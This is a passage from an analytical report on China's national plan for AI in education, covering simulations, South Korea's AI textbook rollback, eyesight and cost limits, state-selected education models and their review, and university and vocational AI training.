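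| Voltage | Current in the simulation | Current on the bench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 V | 0.20 A | 0.18 A |
| 2 V | 0.40 A | 0.36 A |
| 3 V | 0.60 A | 0.54 A |

Results from the simulation and the real circuit both show that doubling the voltage doubles the current. The simulation shows this more clearly, and pupils can try twenty resistors in the time it takes to wire up one. They can also cause a short circuit without burning anything and watch the charges move, which is impossible in a real circuit.

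But only the pupil at the bench has to explain why the resistance comes out at 5.6 ohms. The cause could be the clip, the meter, the pupil's reading of the scale or the resistor. Finding the cause is a large part of experimental science, and a simulation can teach it only if the developer has built in such faults. Developers can also leave out real effects. For example, the filament of a light bulb gains resistance as it heats up, but a simple simulation may treat that resistance as constant.

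Virtual equipment can prepare pupils to use real equipment. Finkelstein and colleagues (2005) compared American university students who learned about circuits with a simulation with others who used real bulbs, meters and wires. The simulation group later did better on questions about the concepts and at building and explaining a real circuit. In a review of the research, de Jong, Linn and Zacharia (2013) concluded that combining virtual and physical experiments often works better than either alone.

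Chinese policy is consistent with this. In 2019 the education ministry recommended virtual and augmented reality for experiments that are dangerous, or too fast or slow to observe, and wanted practical experiments included in the zhongkao. In July 2026 it issued a guide to "learning by doing" in science for grades 1 to 9. The risk is that schools without a laboratory may treat virtual experiments as a full replacement for real ones. A box of batteries and resistors costs much less than a class set of tablets, so for this experiment these schools should buy the box first.

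AI could add the most between the simulation and the real experiment. A system that had followed Lin's work in the simulation could prompt Lin to predict the result of the real experiment, and afterwards to explain why the results differ. Measure 7 suggests roughly this by combining interactive virtual experiments with individual feedback.

Vocational colleges are furthest along in building the "future" rooms of measure 12, because mistakes with industrial machines are expensive. Reports from the World Digital Education Conference in Hangzhou in May 2026 give several examples. The German professor René Simon has students practise at home on a digital twin, a virtual copy of a machine, before they use the real one in the laboratory. A mechanical and electrical engineering college in Zhejiang pairs online simulations with practice on real machines. Han Xibin, a professor at Tsinghua, warned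 at the conference that most training, real or virtual, still focuses on single skills and cannot reproduce how a company works. Graduates therefore need further training once they have a job.

### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea moved much faster than China. It introduced AI textbooks for English, mathematics and computing in some grades in March 2025, and the government planned to extend them to most subjects by 2028, according to The Sun's *30% of South Korean elementary schools using AI textbooks*. Before the launch, World Education Blog's *AI textbooks to arrive in Korea* (2025) explained that the books would gather data on pupils in real time so that teachers could adapt their lessons.

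South Korea planned to make AI digital textbooks compulsory, but in January 2025 the government changed this to a one-year voluntary trial, Scroll.in reported. About a third of schools joined. The rate was 24 per cent in Seoul but 100 per cent in Daegu, according to Asia Business Daily's *Low Adoption Rate of AI Digital Textbooks... Daegu Achieves 100%*. This gap suggests that local education offices influenced the decision more than schools' opinions of the product did.

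In August 2025 South Korea's National Assembly reclassified AI textbooks as teaching material. Headteachers could still choose them but had to find the money themselves. Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'* forecast that subscription fees would double to around 100,000 won and that use would drop to 2 or 3 per cent of schools. Use actually fell from 37 per cent in the first semester to about 19 per cent in the second.

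Breeze in Busan's *South Korea Reverses AI Textbook Policy After Public and Legal Pushback* (2025) lists technical failures, legal confusion and public opposition among the policy's problems, and blames the government for relying on regulation without a law behind it. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education* reports that teachers felt overwhelmed and that parents worried about screen time, privacy and dependence on devices. Politics decided the outcome, because President Yoon Suk-yeol, who had championed the AI textbooks, lost office in April 2025, and his successor, Lee Jae-myung, had promised to drop the policy.

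| Problem in South Korea | Does it apply to China? |
|---|---|
| Technical failures in class | Yes, especially in schools with weak networks |
| Unprepared teachers | Yes; training for all teachers began only in October 2026 |
| Parents' worries about screens and privacy | Yes, but parents have fewer ways to act on them |
| National launch on a fixed date | No; the plan calls for pilots and sets no launch date |
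| Weak legal basis | Mostly no; the ministry already controls textbook approval |
| New president and hostile parliament | No |

By starting with pilots, China avoids South Korea's most obvious mistake, which was to have millions of pupils depend on the textbooks before teachers and publishers had time to find the faults. Money alone would not have prevented this, since the South Korean government had budgeted $43.2 million to monitor the textbooks in 6,000 schools and train 1,200 digital tutors, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence in Public Schools*.

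The political difference has both a benefit and a drawback for China. Chinese publishers can invest without fearing that an election will wipe out the market. But if Chinese pilots disappoint, the officials who run them will have little reason to publish the results. In South Korea, by contrast, members of parliament obtained adoption figures for each region, newspapers printed them, and a failing product lost its privileges within one semester.

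### Screens, eyesight and cost

More than half of Chinese children and teenagers are short-sighted, as are about four fifths of senior high school pupils. Short sight is one of five problems covered by a child health plan that 13 government departments published in December 2025, according to the Kunming newspaper 春城晚报.

Under a 2018 plan by eight government departments to prevent short-sightedness, teaching with electronic devices should not exceed 30 per cent of total teaching time, and homework should normally be on paper. Based on the number of lessons in the 2022 curriculum plan, the limit allows about 72 minutes of device use a day in grades 3 to 6 and 92 minutes in grades 7 to 9. Chinese, mathematics and foreign languages take up 39 to 45 per cent of lesson time, so a school that used digital textbooks in every lesson in these subjects would break the limit. Digital textbooks can therefore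 supplement printed ones in grades 1 to 9 but cannot replace them unless the government relaxes the rule.

The evidence supports some limit, though not this exact one. A review of 45 studies by Ha and colleagues (2025) found that each additional hour of daily screen time was associated with 21 per cent higher odds of short-sightedness. Most of these studies were observational, and children who use screens a lot may also read more on paper or go outside less. The evidence on time outdoors is stronger. In a randomised trial at 12 schools in Guangzhou, He and colleagues (2015) added 40 minutes of outdoor activity to each school day at some of the schools. After three years, 30 per cent of pupils at those schools had become short-sighted, compared with 40 per cent at the others. A school that worries about eyesight should protect outdoor breaks first, whether its pupils read from paper or screens.

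Delgado and colleagues (2018) combined 54 studies and found that people understood texts a little better on paper than on screens, particularly when they had limited time. This is a reason to keep long passages in print and use the digital version for what paper cannot do, such as marking an exercise or simulating a circuit.

Cost may be the strongest objection. The central government has paid about 105 yuan a year for each primary pupil's textbooks. A 1,500-yuan tablet that lasts four years costs 375 yuan a year, before repairs, software and technical support. For all 156.9 million pupils in grades 1 to 9, that would be almost 59 billion yuan a year. Schools cannot pass the software costs on to families, because rules from 2019 forbid charging for educational apps that a school requires everyone to use, but those rules do not solve the problem of paying for the tablets. If ten classes shared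 one set of tablets, the yearly cost would fall to less than 40 yuan per pupil, and each class could still use them for three lessons a week.

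## State-backed models, computing power and money

The AI functions on a school tablet usually run on large models in distant data centres. Measures 10, 11 and 14 of the plan cover how these models are trained, tested and paid for. The Chinese Ministry of Education and its four partners want a national computing service for education, shared collections of training text, state-organised large models for each stage of education, and a national base for trying out new products. They also plan to put the best AI agents on the national platform. Under measure 14, they encourage schools, companies and research institutes to write standards for testing large models, and they encourage authorities to buy services.

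They want to organise models centrally to avoid "resource waste and low-level redundant development". Overlapping projects are easy to find. Zhejiang University has built separate models for AI education, law, finance and accounting, according to Peking University's *Zhejiang University’s “Zhihai Series” LLMs for AI-powered Courses in Vertical Domains*. The tutoring company TAL reports that more than 60 Beijing schools are trying a model it developed with Beijing Normal University. On 17 April 2026, a week after the ministry published the plan, Tsinghua University's primary school presented its own teaching model (清华大学, 2026). The market research firm iResearch names 17 education models in its *2026年中国GenAI+教育行业发展报告* (2026) and notes that the list is incomplete.

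### What is worth sharing

Most developers of education models start with a general model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on textbooks, exam questions and sample conversations. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of text.

Training a small model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text takes 8.4 × 10²² calculations. Adapting it with another billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹, or 2,000 times fewer. A chip performing 400 trillion calculations a second would need almost seven years for the first job and 29 hours for the second. Thirty universities that each adapt the same general model therefore waste little computing power. They waste more effort collecting the same textbooks and testing for the same mistakes, so shared text and shared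 tests are the most useful parts of the scheme.

Everyday use also costs little per pupil, at least for text. Suppose that 200 million pupils ask ten questions a day, that each question and answer uses 1,000 tokens, and that a million tokens cost two yuan (an invented price). This would cost 4 million yuan a day, or about four yuan per pupil over 200 school days, compared with 375 yuan a year for the tablet in the earlier example. Speech, video and the rush of questions at homework time would raise the bill. Pooling computing power helps with the rush, because a district that runs its own machines has to buy enough of them for its busiest hour.

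The national service would connect computing centres, companies and universities through CERNET, the country's education and research network. The five bodies do not give the service's capacity or say what schools would pay. Their priorities for the shared text are ideological and political education, subject knowledge and scientific research. They also want to explore updating education data from platforms, journals and devices, which could include the devices pupils use.

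### The 37 selected models

At the press conference on 10 April, Zhou Dawang of the education ministry said the ministry had selected 23 large models for education and 14 for particular subject fields in 2025, 陈 reported. The word he used, 遴选, means choosing from candidates, so the ministry seems so far to have judged other people's models more than it has developed its own. 陈's report does not name the 37 models or explain how the ministry compared them.

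The national platform has an "AI testing ground" (AI试验场) for trying out AI tools. Its agent for schools is called Yu Xiaomiao (育小苗, roughly "raising seedlings"). Zhou said the agent had effectively supported teaching suited to each pupil, but gave no user numbers or test results. A month later, at the World Digital Education Conference in Hangzhou, officials presented more AI tools for the schools platform and a first batch of agents for higher education. They also began large-scale use of an AI tutor for school science, according to Beijing Normal University's collection of conference reports.

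One of the selected models is probably 商学智脑, or "Business Brain", from Zhejiang Gongshang University. The university says it is in the ministry's first batch of education models and is the only one from Zhejiang. It specialises in trade, private business, financial technology and the digital economy, and serves teaching, study, research, administration and local industry. The university says it has "558T" of specialist data. If this means terabytes, much of the data is probably databases, scans or video, because that much plain text would be several times what developers typically use to train a leading general model.

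The university reports marked improvements in accuracy, speed and efficiency, but in its description it gives no scores and does not name any test or the underlying general model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the specialist data helped. A fair test would give Business Brain and the unadapted general model the same business questions and access to the same documents.

EduChat, from East China Normal University, is much better documented. Dan and colleagues (2023) built it on LLaMA, a model from the American company Meta, and later released versions built on Chinese models. They trained it with textbooks, exam questions and about four million sample instructions, and tested it on C-Eval, a set of nearly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. C-Eval measures whether a model knows the answer, but not whether it can lead a pupil to the answer, which is what a school like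 Funan needs.

Many systems that universities and companies call their own depend on general models in the same way. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU launches educational intelligent agent platform* (2025) describes a campus platform based mainly on open-source models. A training course at the university shows staff how to build agents there with Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen or Zhipu's model. TAL and Zuoyebang combine their own education models with DeepSeek, according to iResearch. Using general models saves money, but somebody has to retest the educational product whenever the supplier changes the model.

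### Testing before release

The Chinese term for the plan's test base, 中试, refers to the trial stage between the laboratory and mass production. The plan's English edition calls it an "Application Demonstration Base", which suggests a place to display products. 陈 reported that the ministry was still planning the base in April.

Other fields are further along. In 2025 Beijing began building a base for medical AI with shared computing power, data, models and applications, according to Beijing Municipal Health Commission's *From Laying a Solid Foundation to Empowerment and Efficiency Enhancement* (2026). Construction of a base for industrial software began in Jinan in June 2026. GMT8 Press' *National artificial intelligence test base landed in Jinan* (2026) compares the Jinan base to a driving school because software must practise there under realistic conditions and pass before it enters a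 factory.

Schools have good reason to want something similar, because thorough testing takes a lot of work. If an AI tutor makes no mistakes on 300 test questions, its true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of questions. At that rate, 200 million pupils each asking ten questions a day would get 20 million wrong answers a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 questions without a single mistake. No school could do this for every product, but a national base could test each product once and publish the result.

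A base would also have to test how a product behaves in a lesson. In the example of Lin, the invented pupil with the minus-sign problem, testers could check whether an agent finds the mistake, whether it gives away the answer, and whether it still responds when 45 pupils use it at once.

Some common standards already exist. The World Digital Education Alliance, an international body with a secretariat at Beijing Normal University, issued a reference framework for large models in education in 2025, and a standard for AI education applications followed at the Hangzhou conference. Sharing products can also reduce duplication without a central model. More than 1,100 institutions use some of the applications in Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications' "app supermarket" for education, according to the conference reports.

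The selection of agents for the national platform will matter a lot, because a free product that the ministry recommends has an advantage over any rival. The ministry has helped to choose the models, promote them and judge their success. Its choices would be easier to trust if it published the test questions and the scores of rejected products after each round.

### Political education and content review

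In AI research, "value alignment" usually means making a system act in accordance with human intentions and values, and researchers disagree about whose values should count. The five bodies use the phrase in measure 10 without defining it, but the rest of the plan leaves little doubt that they mainly mean the Party's values. They commit to following the Party's directives on education and its leadership throughout the work. Measure 6 provides for large models for ideological and political education, which is to become "immersive" and available at all times.

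Such a model could explain a speech by Xi Jinping, set questions on Party history or play a historical figure. Universities are already buying simpler versions. In iResearch's sample of university tenders, administrative systems made up 17 per cent of generative AI projects, and these systems included AI assistants for political education. An assistant that is always available could make a dull compulsory subject more interesting. But students may not be candid with it if they suspect the university can read the conversation.

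Measure 16 calls for a deeper security review of education models to ensure that their output is "positive, healthy, and oriented toward social good". China already has general rules of this kind. Since August 2023, providers of generative AI to the public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and those whose services can influence public opinion have to register with the authorities. Technical requirements from 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, show what a review involves:

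| Test | Minimum number of questions | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the content acceptable? | 2,000 in the question bank | At least 90% of a sample |
| Does the model refuse forbidden questions? | 500 | At least 95% |
| Does it answer permitted questions? | 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The questions cover 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination, violence and breaches of privacy. Testing for many of these is uncontroversial, since no country wants a school chatbot to encourage self-harm. A 90 per cent pass rate would be too low for that risk, and the graded security standards in measure 16 could set a higher one for children.

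The last test discourages companies from making a model that refuses everything political, but Chinese chatbots still generally decline to discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. This limits what pupils can learn about checking AI. A teacher can ask a class to compare two chatbots' answers to a geometry problem and find the mistake. The exercise fails for a sensitive question about Chinese history, because both chatbots have passed the same review and probably leave out the same things. The AI literacy framework of November 2026 nevertheless calls for pupils to think critically and evaluate content.

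Institutions also conduct reviews. On a Peking University form for registering in-house models, developers have to give the general model's name and state whether it is Chinese or foreign and whether it has a state registration number. They also have to say where the system runs and whether its users include minors. Beijing's 2024 plan for AI in education lists ideology among the risks to guard against.

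### Planning schools as births fall

Measure 8 provides for an "education brain" (教育智能大脑), a system to support services, management and decisions. The authorities would use AI to forecast population and industrial trends and adjust resources, including the subjects universities offer. A related platform would match graduates with jobs. Caixin's *China Unveils National ‘AI+Education’ Plan to Transform Classrooms by 2030* (2026) lists demographic forecasting among the strategy's main targets. The education minister has made AI for governance one of six priorities for 2026 to 2030, according to China Policy's *six new AI education centres*.

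Births in China fell from 14.65 million in 2019 to 7.92 million in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. The number of new primary pupils will therefore fall by almost half between the mid-2020s and the early 2030s, and the number of new junior high pupils will do the same six years later.

Forecasting how many children will start school nationwide in 2031 doesn't require AI, because they have already been born. Predicting where they will live is harder. If a hypothetical county had 2,000 births in 2025 and 90 per cent of those children started school there, it would need 40 first-grade classes of 45. If more families left for the cities and only 70 per cent started there, it would need about 31. Software could improve the estimate by using data on vaccinations, residence permits, new housing and kindergarten places. To test whether it does, the authorities should compare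 its forecasts with actual enrolment and with a simple calculation based on births and past migration.

Officials would need more than a perfect forecast to decide whether to close a school. Wu Zhangde, who spoke at the Hangzhou conference, runs a rural boarding school in Kaihua County, Zhejiang, with 72 children in six classes. A system that minimised the cost per pupil would probably recommend closing it. Wu said the school uses AI to make up for what it lacks, so the same technology could help keep it open. China has closed schools too quickly before. Between 2000 and 2010 the number of rural primary schools fell by about half, and many young children had to travel long distances or board. An education brain should therefore show officials each child's journey to school as well as the savings.

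### From $31 million to $83 billion

In *Inside China's drive to build an AI-native generation*, Reuters found spending commitments of at least $31 million over a year in more than 100 procurement documents for AI classroom equipment, training and teaching platforms. It also cited iResearch's estimate of just under $83 billion for all digital education in 2025, about 2,700 times as much.

Most of the gap arises because the figures cover different things. iResearch's total of 551.5 billion yuan includes ordinary computers, networks and software, and about a third of it (183.2 billion) belongs to universities and higher vocational colleges. The table converts narrower estimates from the same report at the exchange rate implied by Reuters's figure.

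| What the figure covers | Billion yuan | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| All digital education | 551.5 | 83 billion |
| Institutions' projects that involve generative AI | 144.8 | 22 billion |
| The generative AI itself within those projects | 28.1 | 4.2 billion |
| Documents found by Reuters | 0.2 | 31 million |

The third figure is still more than 130 times the fourth. Reuters added up the documents it could find, and says the true sum is probably far higher because the spending is scattered over thousands of local budgets. Three tenders from Shanghai in 2026 support this. A college in Minhang District budgeted 9.8 million yuan for a system of teaching agents and 1 million for AI course materials and activities, and the city's teacher-education college budgeted 17 million for digital teaching support. These two buyers in one city budgeted about $4.2 million between them, equal to 13 per cent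 of Reuters's total.

iResearch's figures probably err in the other direction. They are estimates from interviews and a sample of tenders, and the AI figures count what institutions intend to buy, which may differ from what suppliers deliver that year. The total for digital education is at least plausible. It equals about 8.5 per cent of what China spent on education in 2023, and in 2011 the education ministry told governments to reserve at least 8 per cent of education funds for information technology.

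Reuters also quotes iResearch as finding that generative AI made up 46 per cent of AI education procurement. This is the share of tenders that involved generative AI, regardless of their value, in a sample of 218 from schools and local education authorities. iResearch searched for tenders with terms such as "large model" and "smart education", and it warns that the share among all tenders is probably lower. It estimates the share by value at 20 to 30 per cent for kindergartens and schools.

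In 52 per cent of these generative AI projects, the AI came with infrastructure such as servers and data systems. Only 10 per cent were mainly meant to help teachers. Shanghai and Zhejiang have begun to buy AI agents and packages of tokens, while Yunnan and Xinjiang still buy mostly smart blackboards, networks and equipment for exam rooms. A free national model would therefore help Yunnan's schools less than it seems unless they also get the equipment to use it.

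### What the companies sell

| Company | Products for schools and universities | Products for families |
|---|---|---|
| iFLYTEK | Smart classrooms, teaching management, the Sparklight assistant | Learning tablets |
| Alibaba | Qwen models, free to download | Free AI tools and courses for young people |
| Huawei | AI practice labs for universities | None reported |
| Baidu | Computing power, custom models for universities | Study apps and learning tablets |
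| ByteDance | Lesson preparation and analysis of pupils' progress | Doubao's study app |

Xinhua describes Huawei's labs. The first reported lab, at Beijing Institute of Technology, combines AI with robotics, law and chemistry. Alibaba told Reuters about its programme for young people. Most of the other information comes from iResearch.

iFLYTEK won tenders worth 2.3 billion yuan in 2025 that involved its Spark model, according to iResearch. This is about eleven times Reuters's total, although it includes customers outside education. Its consumer business is also growing fast, by 40 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025. Across the industry, iResearch expects families and adult learners to have spent more on products with generative AI in 2025 (199.4 billion yuan) than schools and universities did. TAL earned about 30 per cent of its revenue from learning devices and related products.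 Based on its revenue of $770 million in a single quarter, that would be some $230 million in three months.

Security rules favour domestic suppliers. iResearch found that universities generally insist on running AI on their own machines and on compatibility with Chinese hardware and software. Shanghai University of Engineering Science includes such a requirement in a tender for a campus AI system that would mark homework, detect copying and map course content. Other universities are buying much the same functions, although measure 10 is supposed to prevent such duplication.

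Free models do not make schools independent of the companies either. A school can download Qwen without paying Alibaba, but it then needs computers powerful enough to run it, which Alibaba also rents out. The national computing service may well use the same companies' data centres, but it could still save money because a single national buyer can negotiate a better price than a district like Minhang.

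## Universities, vocational colleges and adult learners

Measures 2, 3 and 4 of the plan cover university students, vocational students and working adults. The Chinese Ministry of Education and its four partners want universities to teach AI to everyone, vocational colleges to rework traditional trades, and adults to have short courses that count towards a qualification. Measure 9 deals with AI in research. Training people for work with AI is difficult because a bachelor's degree takes four years and the technology can change within months.

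### An AI course for every student

Measure 2 promotes AI as a basic course at universities. The Chinese verb, 推动, means to promote or push forward, which is weaker than Zou's word, "required". The Ministry of Education does not set a number of hours. It asks for textbooks written for different groups of subjects and for "short, practical, and new" courses on recent developments.

Some leading universities started earlier. Since September 2024, Nanjing University has required all new undergraduates to take an introductory AI course, and they can then take courses on AI in particular disciplines. Zhejiang University teaches separate versions of its introductory course for science and engineering, the social sciences, and the humanities and arts. A credit at a Chinese university usually represents 16 class hours, so a typical two-credit course has 32 hours and makes up about 1.3 per cent of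 a 150-credit degree. That is enough time to explain how a model learns from examples and to study its mistakes, but not to train students in other fields as programmers.

Fudan University in Shanghai offers a wider choice, with 100 or more AI courses. Its president, Jin Li, said more than 13,000 students had taken at least one. Fudan has well over 30,000 students, so most had not yet done so. It also has 41 dual degrees that combine AI with another subject, and a scheme in which doctoral students earn a master's degree in AI alongside their doctorate. The first ten students in that scheme all came from journalism and communication.

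### What students already do with AI

Most students were using AI before their universities taught it. For *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students*, Fan and Liu (2026) surveyed 915 humanities and social science students in January 2025 about how they used AI and how it had affected them. Three quarters used it for theses or coursework, and more than two thirds used it to understand theories or find literature.

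| Effect on | Better | No change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning efficiency | 96% | 3% | under 1% |
| Academic performance | 79% | 18% | 3% |
| Motivation | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Creativity | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Independent thinking | 56% | 18% | 26% |

The gap between the second row and the last is worrying. Fan and Liu point out that university assessment in these subjects rewards fluent, well-organised writing, which AI can easily produce, so students may get better marks without understanding more. Among education students, many of whom will become teachers, about a third said their independent thinking had declined.

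These are students' impressions of themselves, from a convenience sample in which four fifths were women and almost half studied education. One result is particularly doubtful. Students who reported more than three years' experience with generative AI also reported the largest gains in creativity and independent thinking, and Fan and Liu suggest that experience may explain those gains. But ChatGPT had been available for only a little over two years at the time, so many of these students were probably misremembering or counting other software.

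Universities can take some guidance from the survey on what to teach. Two thirds of the students often encountered inaccurate answers, and 71 per cent wanted in-depth practical courses. Almost a quarter favoured a complete ban on generative AI.

### What the ministry's 600,000 students are studying

At the press conference in April, Zhou Dawang of the education ministry gave figures for advanced training in AI: nearly 2,000 master's and doctoral programmes, more than 600,000 students and almost 100,000 graduates a year. The headline of 陈's report places the programmes in a single discipline, intelligent science and technology, which the government added to its list of graduate subjects in 2022.

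That cannot be right. According to the Ministry of Education, 504 institutions in China may award doctorates and 863 may award master's degrees. Even if each taught this discipline at every level it could, there would be only 1,367 programmes. Zhou in fact spoke of "related" programmes, so the total must cover several subjects, probably including computer science, though Zhou did not list them.

The number of students is also hard to interpret. Across all subjects, China has just under four enrolled postgraduates for each one who graduates in a given year, but in Zhou's figures the ratio is more than six. Either enrolment is growing very fast, or Zhou's student and graduate figures cover different groups. For example, the student figure might include undergraduates.

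Even if the figure of 100,000 graduates is accurate, they would be less than 1 per cent of the record 12.7 million people expected to graduate from Chinese universities and colleges in 2026. They matter a great deal to laboratories and AI companies, but what the other 99 per cent learn is more important for graduate employment as a whole.

### How degree subjects open and close

Chinese universities choose their undergraduate majors from a national catalogue that also governs admissions, degrees and official statistics. The Ministry of Education now updates it every year. For most majors, a university only has to register its programme. Experts must approve any major that is new to the catalogue (Ministry of Education, 2025) and any that the state controls, such as those the 2025 catalogue links to national security.

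Since 2025, universities have had a fast track for opening undergraduate degrees in urgent subjects. Six universities used it that year to open degrees in low-altitude technology, which covers drones and other low-flying aircraft, according to China Daily's *Chinese universities add 29 new undergraduate majors*. The national five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for similar treatment of AI and integrated circuits. In December 2025, the State Council's degree committee added a fast track for master's and doctoral subjects to its rules.

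| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Majors new to the catalogue | 29 | 38 |
| Majors in the catalogue | 845 | 883 |
| Share of programmes changed | about 9% | over 10% |

The 2025 share comes from the ministry's announcement that universities had opened 1,839 programmes, stopped admissions to 2,220, closed 1,428 and changed the degree type or length of 157, out of about 62,800. Embodied intelligence, or AI that controls a robot or another machine, is among the majors new in 2026. Nine universities opened it, including Northeastern University in Shenyang, which added six programmes in all, according to NEU (2026).

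Between 2021 and 2025 universities opened 10,200 programmes and closed or suspended 12,200, a net loss of 2,000, or about 3 per cent. *China's universities cut 12,000 'obsolete' degrees amid race to embrace AI era* (Yang, 2026) reports that the cuts fell mainly on the arts, humanities, foreign languages and management. A programme is one major at one university, so if 30 universities drop Japanese, that counts as 30 cuts, and students can still take Japanese elsewhere. Universities can also resume admissions to suspended programmes. The ministry said it had adjusted more than 30 per cent of programmes, a figure that includes openings as well as closures.

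### Forecasting the jobs of 2031

Zhang Duanhong, who directs a centre for education policy research at Tongji University, estimates that a new major takes four to five years from planning to first graduates, according to Xinhua's *As AI reshapes jobs, China's universities race to patch up traditional majors* (2026). A university that proposed a degree in the summer of 2021 could have admitted students in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and seen them graduate in 2026.

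By 20 August 2026, 111 universities had proposed more than 630 new programmes for 2027. Of these, 36 per cent involved intelligent technology, data or digitalisation, according to Yicai Global's *Low-Altitude Tech and Engineering Tops Chinese Universities’ 2026 New Majors List* (2026). Most of their first graduates will look for work in 2031.

When universities all react to the same shortage, they can easily create a surplus. According to a digest from the University of Jinan, blind expansion has already produced too many graduates in the popular subjects of software engineering and statistics. The digest suggests that the planned national platform for matching talent and jobs should issue warnings about such subjects.

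Under measure 8, this platform would survey employers, forecast demand and report on how well training matches it. A linked service would recommend vacancies to students. Provinces already publish lists of subjects with shortages and surpluses, which together cover 473 majors. A national platform could add data on graduates moving between provinces, which no single province can fully track.

Even a correct forecast could lead universities to train too many people. Suppose that employers will need 10,000 new robotics engineers in 2031 and that existing programmes will supply 6,000. If the platform shows a shortage of 4,000 and 200 universities each add 60 places, they will add 12,000 engineers, 8,000 more than needed. The platform would therefore have to show each university what the others are planning, and the ministry might have to stop approving programmes once the gap is filled.

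Current job advertisements are a poor substitute for a forecast. The career site Maimai reported an 8.7-fold rise in AI-related postings in the first four months of 2026 from a year earlier. That growth rate cannot continue until 2031, and a company may advertise one job several times or never fill it.

### Micro-majors

Universities can react faster with a micro-major, a set of three to eight courses that students take alongside their degree, often in the evening or at weekends. In March 2025 the ministry began its "Double Thousand" programme, calling for 1,000 micro-majors and 1,000 courses in vocational skills. Measure 4 adds AI to the programme. By May 2026, 1,433 universities had offered nearly 10,000 micro-majors to about 300,000 students, Xinhua reported. That is an average of about 30 students per micro-major, and less than 1 per cent of all students at Chinese universities and colleges.

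A good micro-major builds on what the student already knows. Guo Haifeng, who studied mining engineering in Xi'an, took one on monitoring ground pressure in mines with AI and big data, and found a job he wanted during his final year. At Yanshan University, engineers from partner companies teach more than half of the six courses in a micro-major on industrial control, and students work with the kind of robots that factories use. These engineers can change an exercise from one week to the next without waiting for a new course catalogue.

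The evidence on employment is thin. Anhui Polytechnic University reports that 34 of the 40 graduates (85 per cent) from the first two cohorts of its AI micro-major found jobs in related fields. With so few graduates, chance alone could move this figure by about ten percentage points either way. Students who volunteer for evening classes are also likely to be more ambitious than their classmates, and might have found good jobs anyway. In a China Youth Daily survey, a little over 60 per cent of those who had taken such programmes said they had gained new professional skills, which is not a high figure for courses that exist to teach them.

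More than 16 per cent of young people in China's labour market are unemployed, according to Yang. If a micro-major helps one graduate win a job that another would have got, the first graduate benefits but unemployment stays the same. Training lowers unemployment only where companies have vacancies they cannot fill, or where better-trained staff allow them to expand. To find out how often this happens, the ministry would need to follow graduates with and without micro-majors for several years, and look at whole regions as well as individuals.

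### From accounting to "big data and accounting"

In measure 3, the Chinese Ministry of Education and its partners ask vocational colleges to respond to AI's effects on jobs by redesigning traditional majors, planning courses with companies, and sharing places for internships and practical training.

Accounting is one example of such a change. In 2021 the ministry revised the catalogue of vocational majors and renamed the college accounting course "big data and accounting". The table lists typical differences, though colleges vary.

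| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Entering invoices, keeping ledgers, preparing tax returns | Checking entries made by software, analysing costs, finding unusual payments |
| Technical training | Accounting software and spreadsheets | Also data analysis and programs that automate routine office work |
| Still needed | Accounting rules and tax law | Accounting rules and tax law |

The last row matters most because a student who does not know when a company may record a sale cannot tell that software has recorded it too early. A college that cuts foundational teaching to make room for new tools would train people to supervise work they do not understand.

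A new course name is also little evidence that the teaching has changed, because a college can rename a course quickly but needs years to retrain teachers and replace equipment. Joint planning with companies, as measure 3 proposes, should help keep the content current. The national five-year plan goes further and encourages leading companies to run or help run vocational schools, according to an extract published by Hangzhou Normal University (2026). However, a company may teach students to operate its own machines and little else. Those students would have to start again if the machines changed or the company closed, so colleges should insist on skills that are useful to other employers too.

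### Courses and credits for working adults

Under Measure 4, the Open University system, which teaches mainly working adults, is to develop AI courses for particular groups. The national platform already has more than 1,000 selected AI courses for different stages of education, according to 陈. The five bodies also want "credit banks" to recognise what adults learn. These registers store proof of completed courses, which learners can later use towards a diploma.

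At the Open University of China, a junior college diploma requires 76 credits, each worth about 18 hours of study. Suppose a warehouse worker named Sun completes a three-credit course on using AI to plan stock. The course takes about 54 hours, or 18 weeks at three hours a week, and the credit bank records the result. Two years later, Sun enrols for a diploma in logistics. Because the diploma includes a similar course, the three credits count towards it, and Sun has 73 left to earn.

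Sun can use the three banked credits only if the diploma has a matching course and the college accepts the earlier one. The content of AI courses also ages quickly, so a college might reasonably refuse a five-year-old credit for a particular AI tool but accept one for statistics. Credit banks could set an expiry date for credits from tool-based courses.

Adults can also take full degrees part-time. In its instructions for 2026, the education ministry's general office encourages universities to open adult degree programmes in AI and other advanced technologies, and separately encourages programmes suited to factory workers, migrant workers, veterans and people with disabilities. In practice, the same programme may not serve both aims. A migrant worker on long shifts is more likely to need a short course during working hours, which only the employer can provide, than a degree in AI. Neither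 the plan nor the instructions require employers to give workers time off.

### Laboratories that run their own experiments

Measure 9 calls for AI agents that help researchers find patterns and solve complex problems. The five bodies suggest developing them through open competitions, in which an institution publishes a problem and whoever offers the best solution gets the project. They also want automated laboratories in which software designs an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software analyses the data and chooses what to try next.

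A robot chemist at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei already works like this. Zhu and colleagues (2023) had it use Martian meteorites to make a catalyst for producing oxygen, in case astronauts ever need to do so on Mars. The metals in the meteorites allowed more than 3.7 million recipes. The robot made and tested a few hundred, and a model trained on these results and on computer simulations predicted which of the others would work best. The robot then made that one and confirmed that it worked.

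This method suits problems with many possible recipes and one result that a machine can measure. It is much less useful when researchers do not yet know what to measure. Automation also affects measure 2, since postgraduates learn to design experiments by trying and making mistakes. A laboratory that leaves the design to software may publish faster but train weaker scientists, unless students have to propose an experiment before they see the software's choice.

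### Matching inventions with companies

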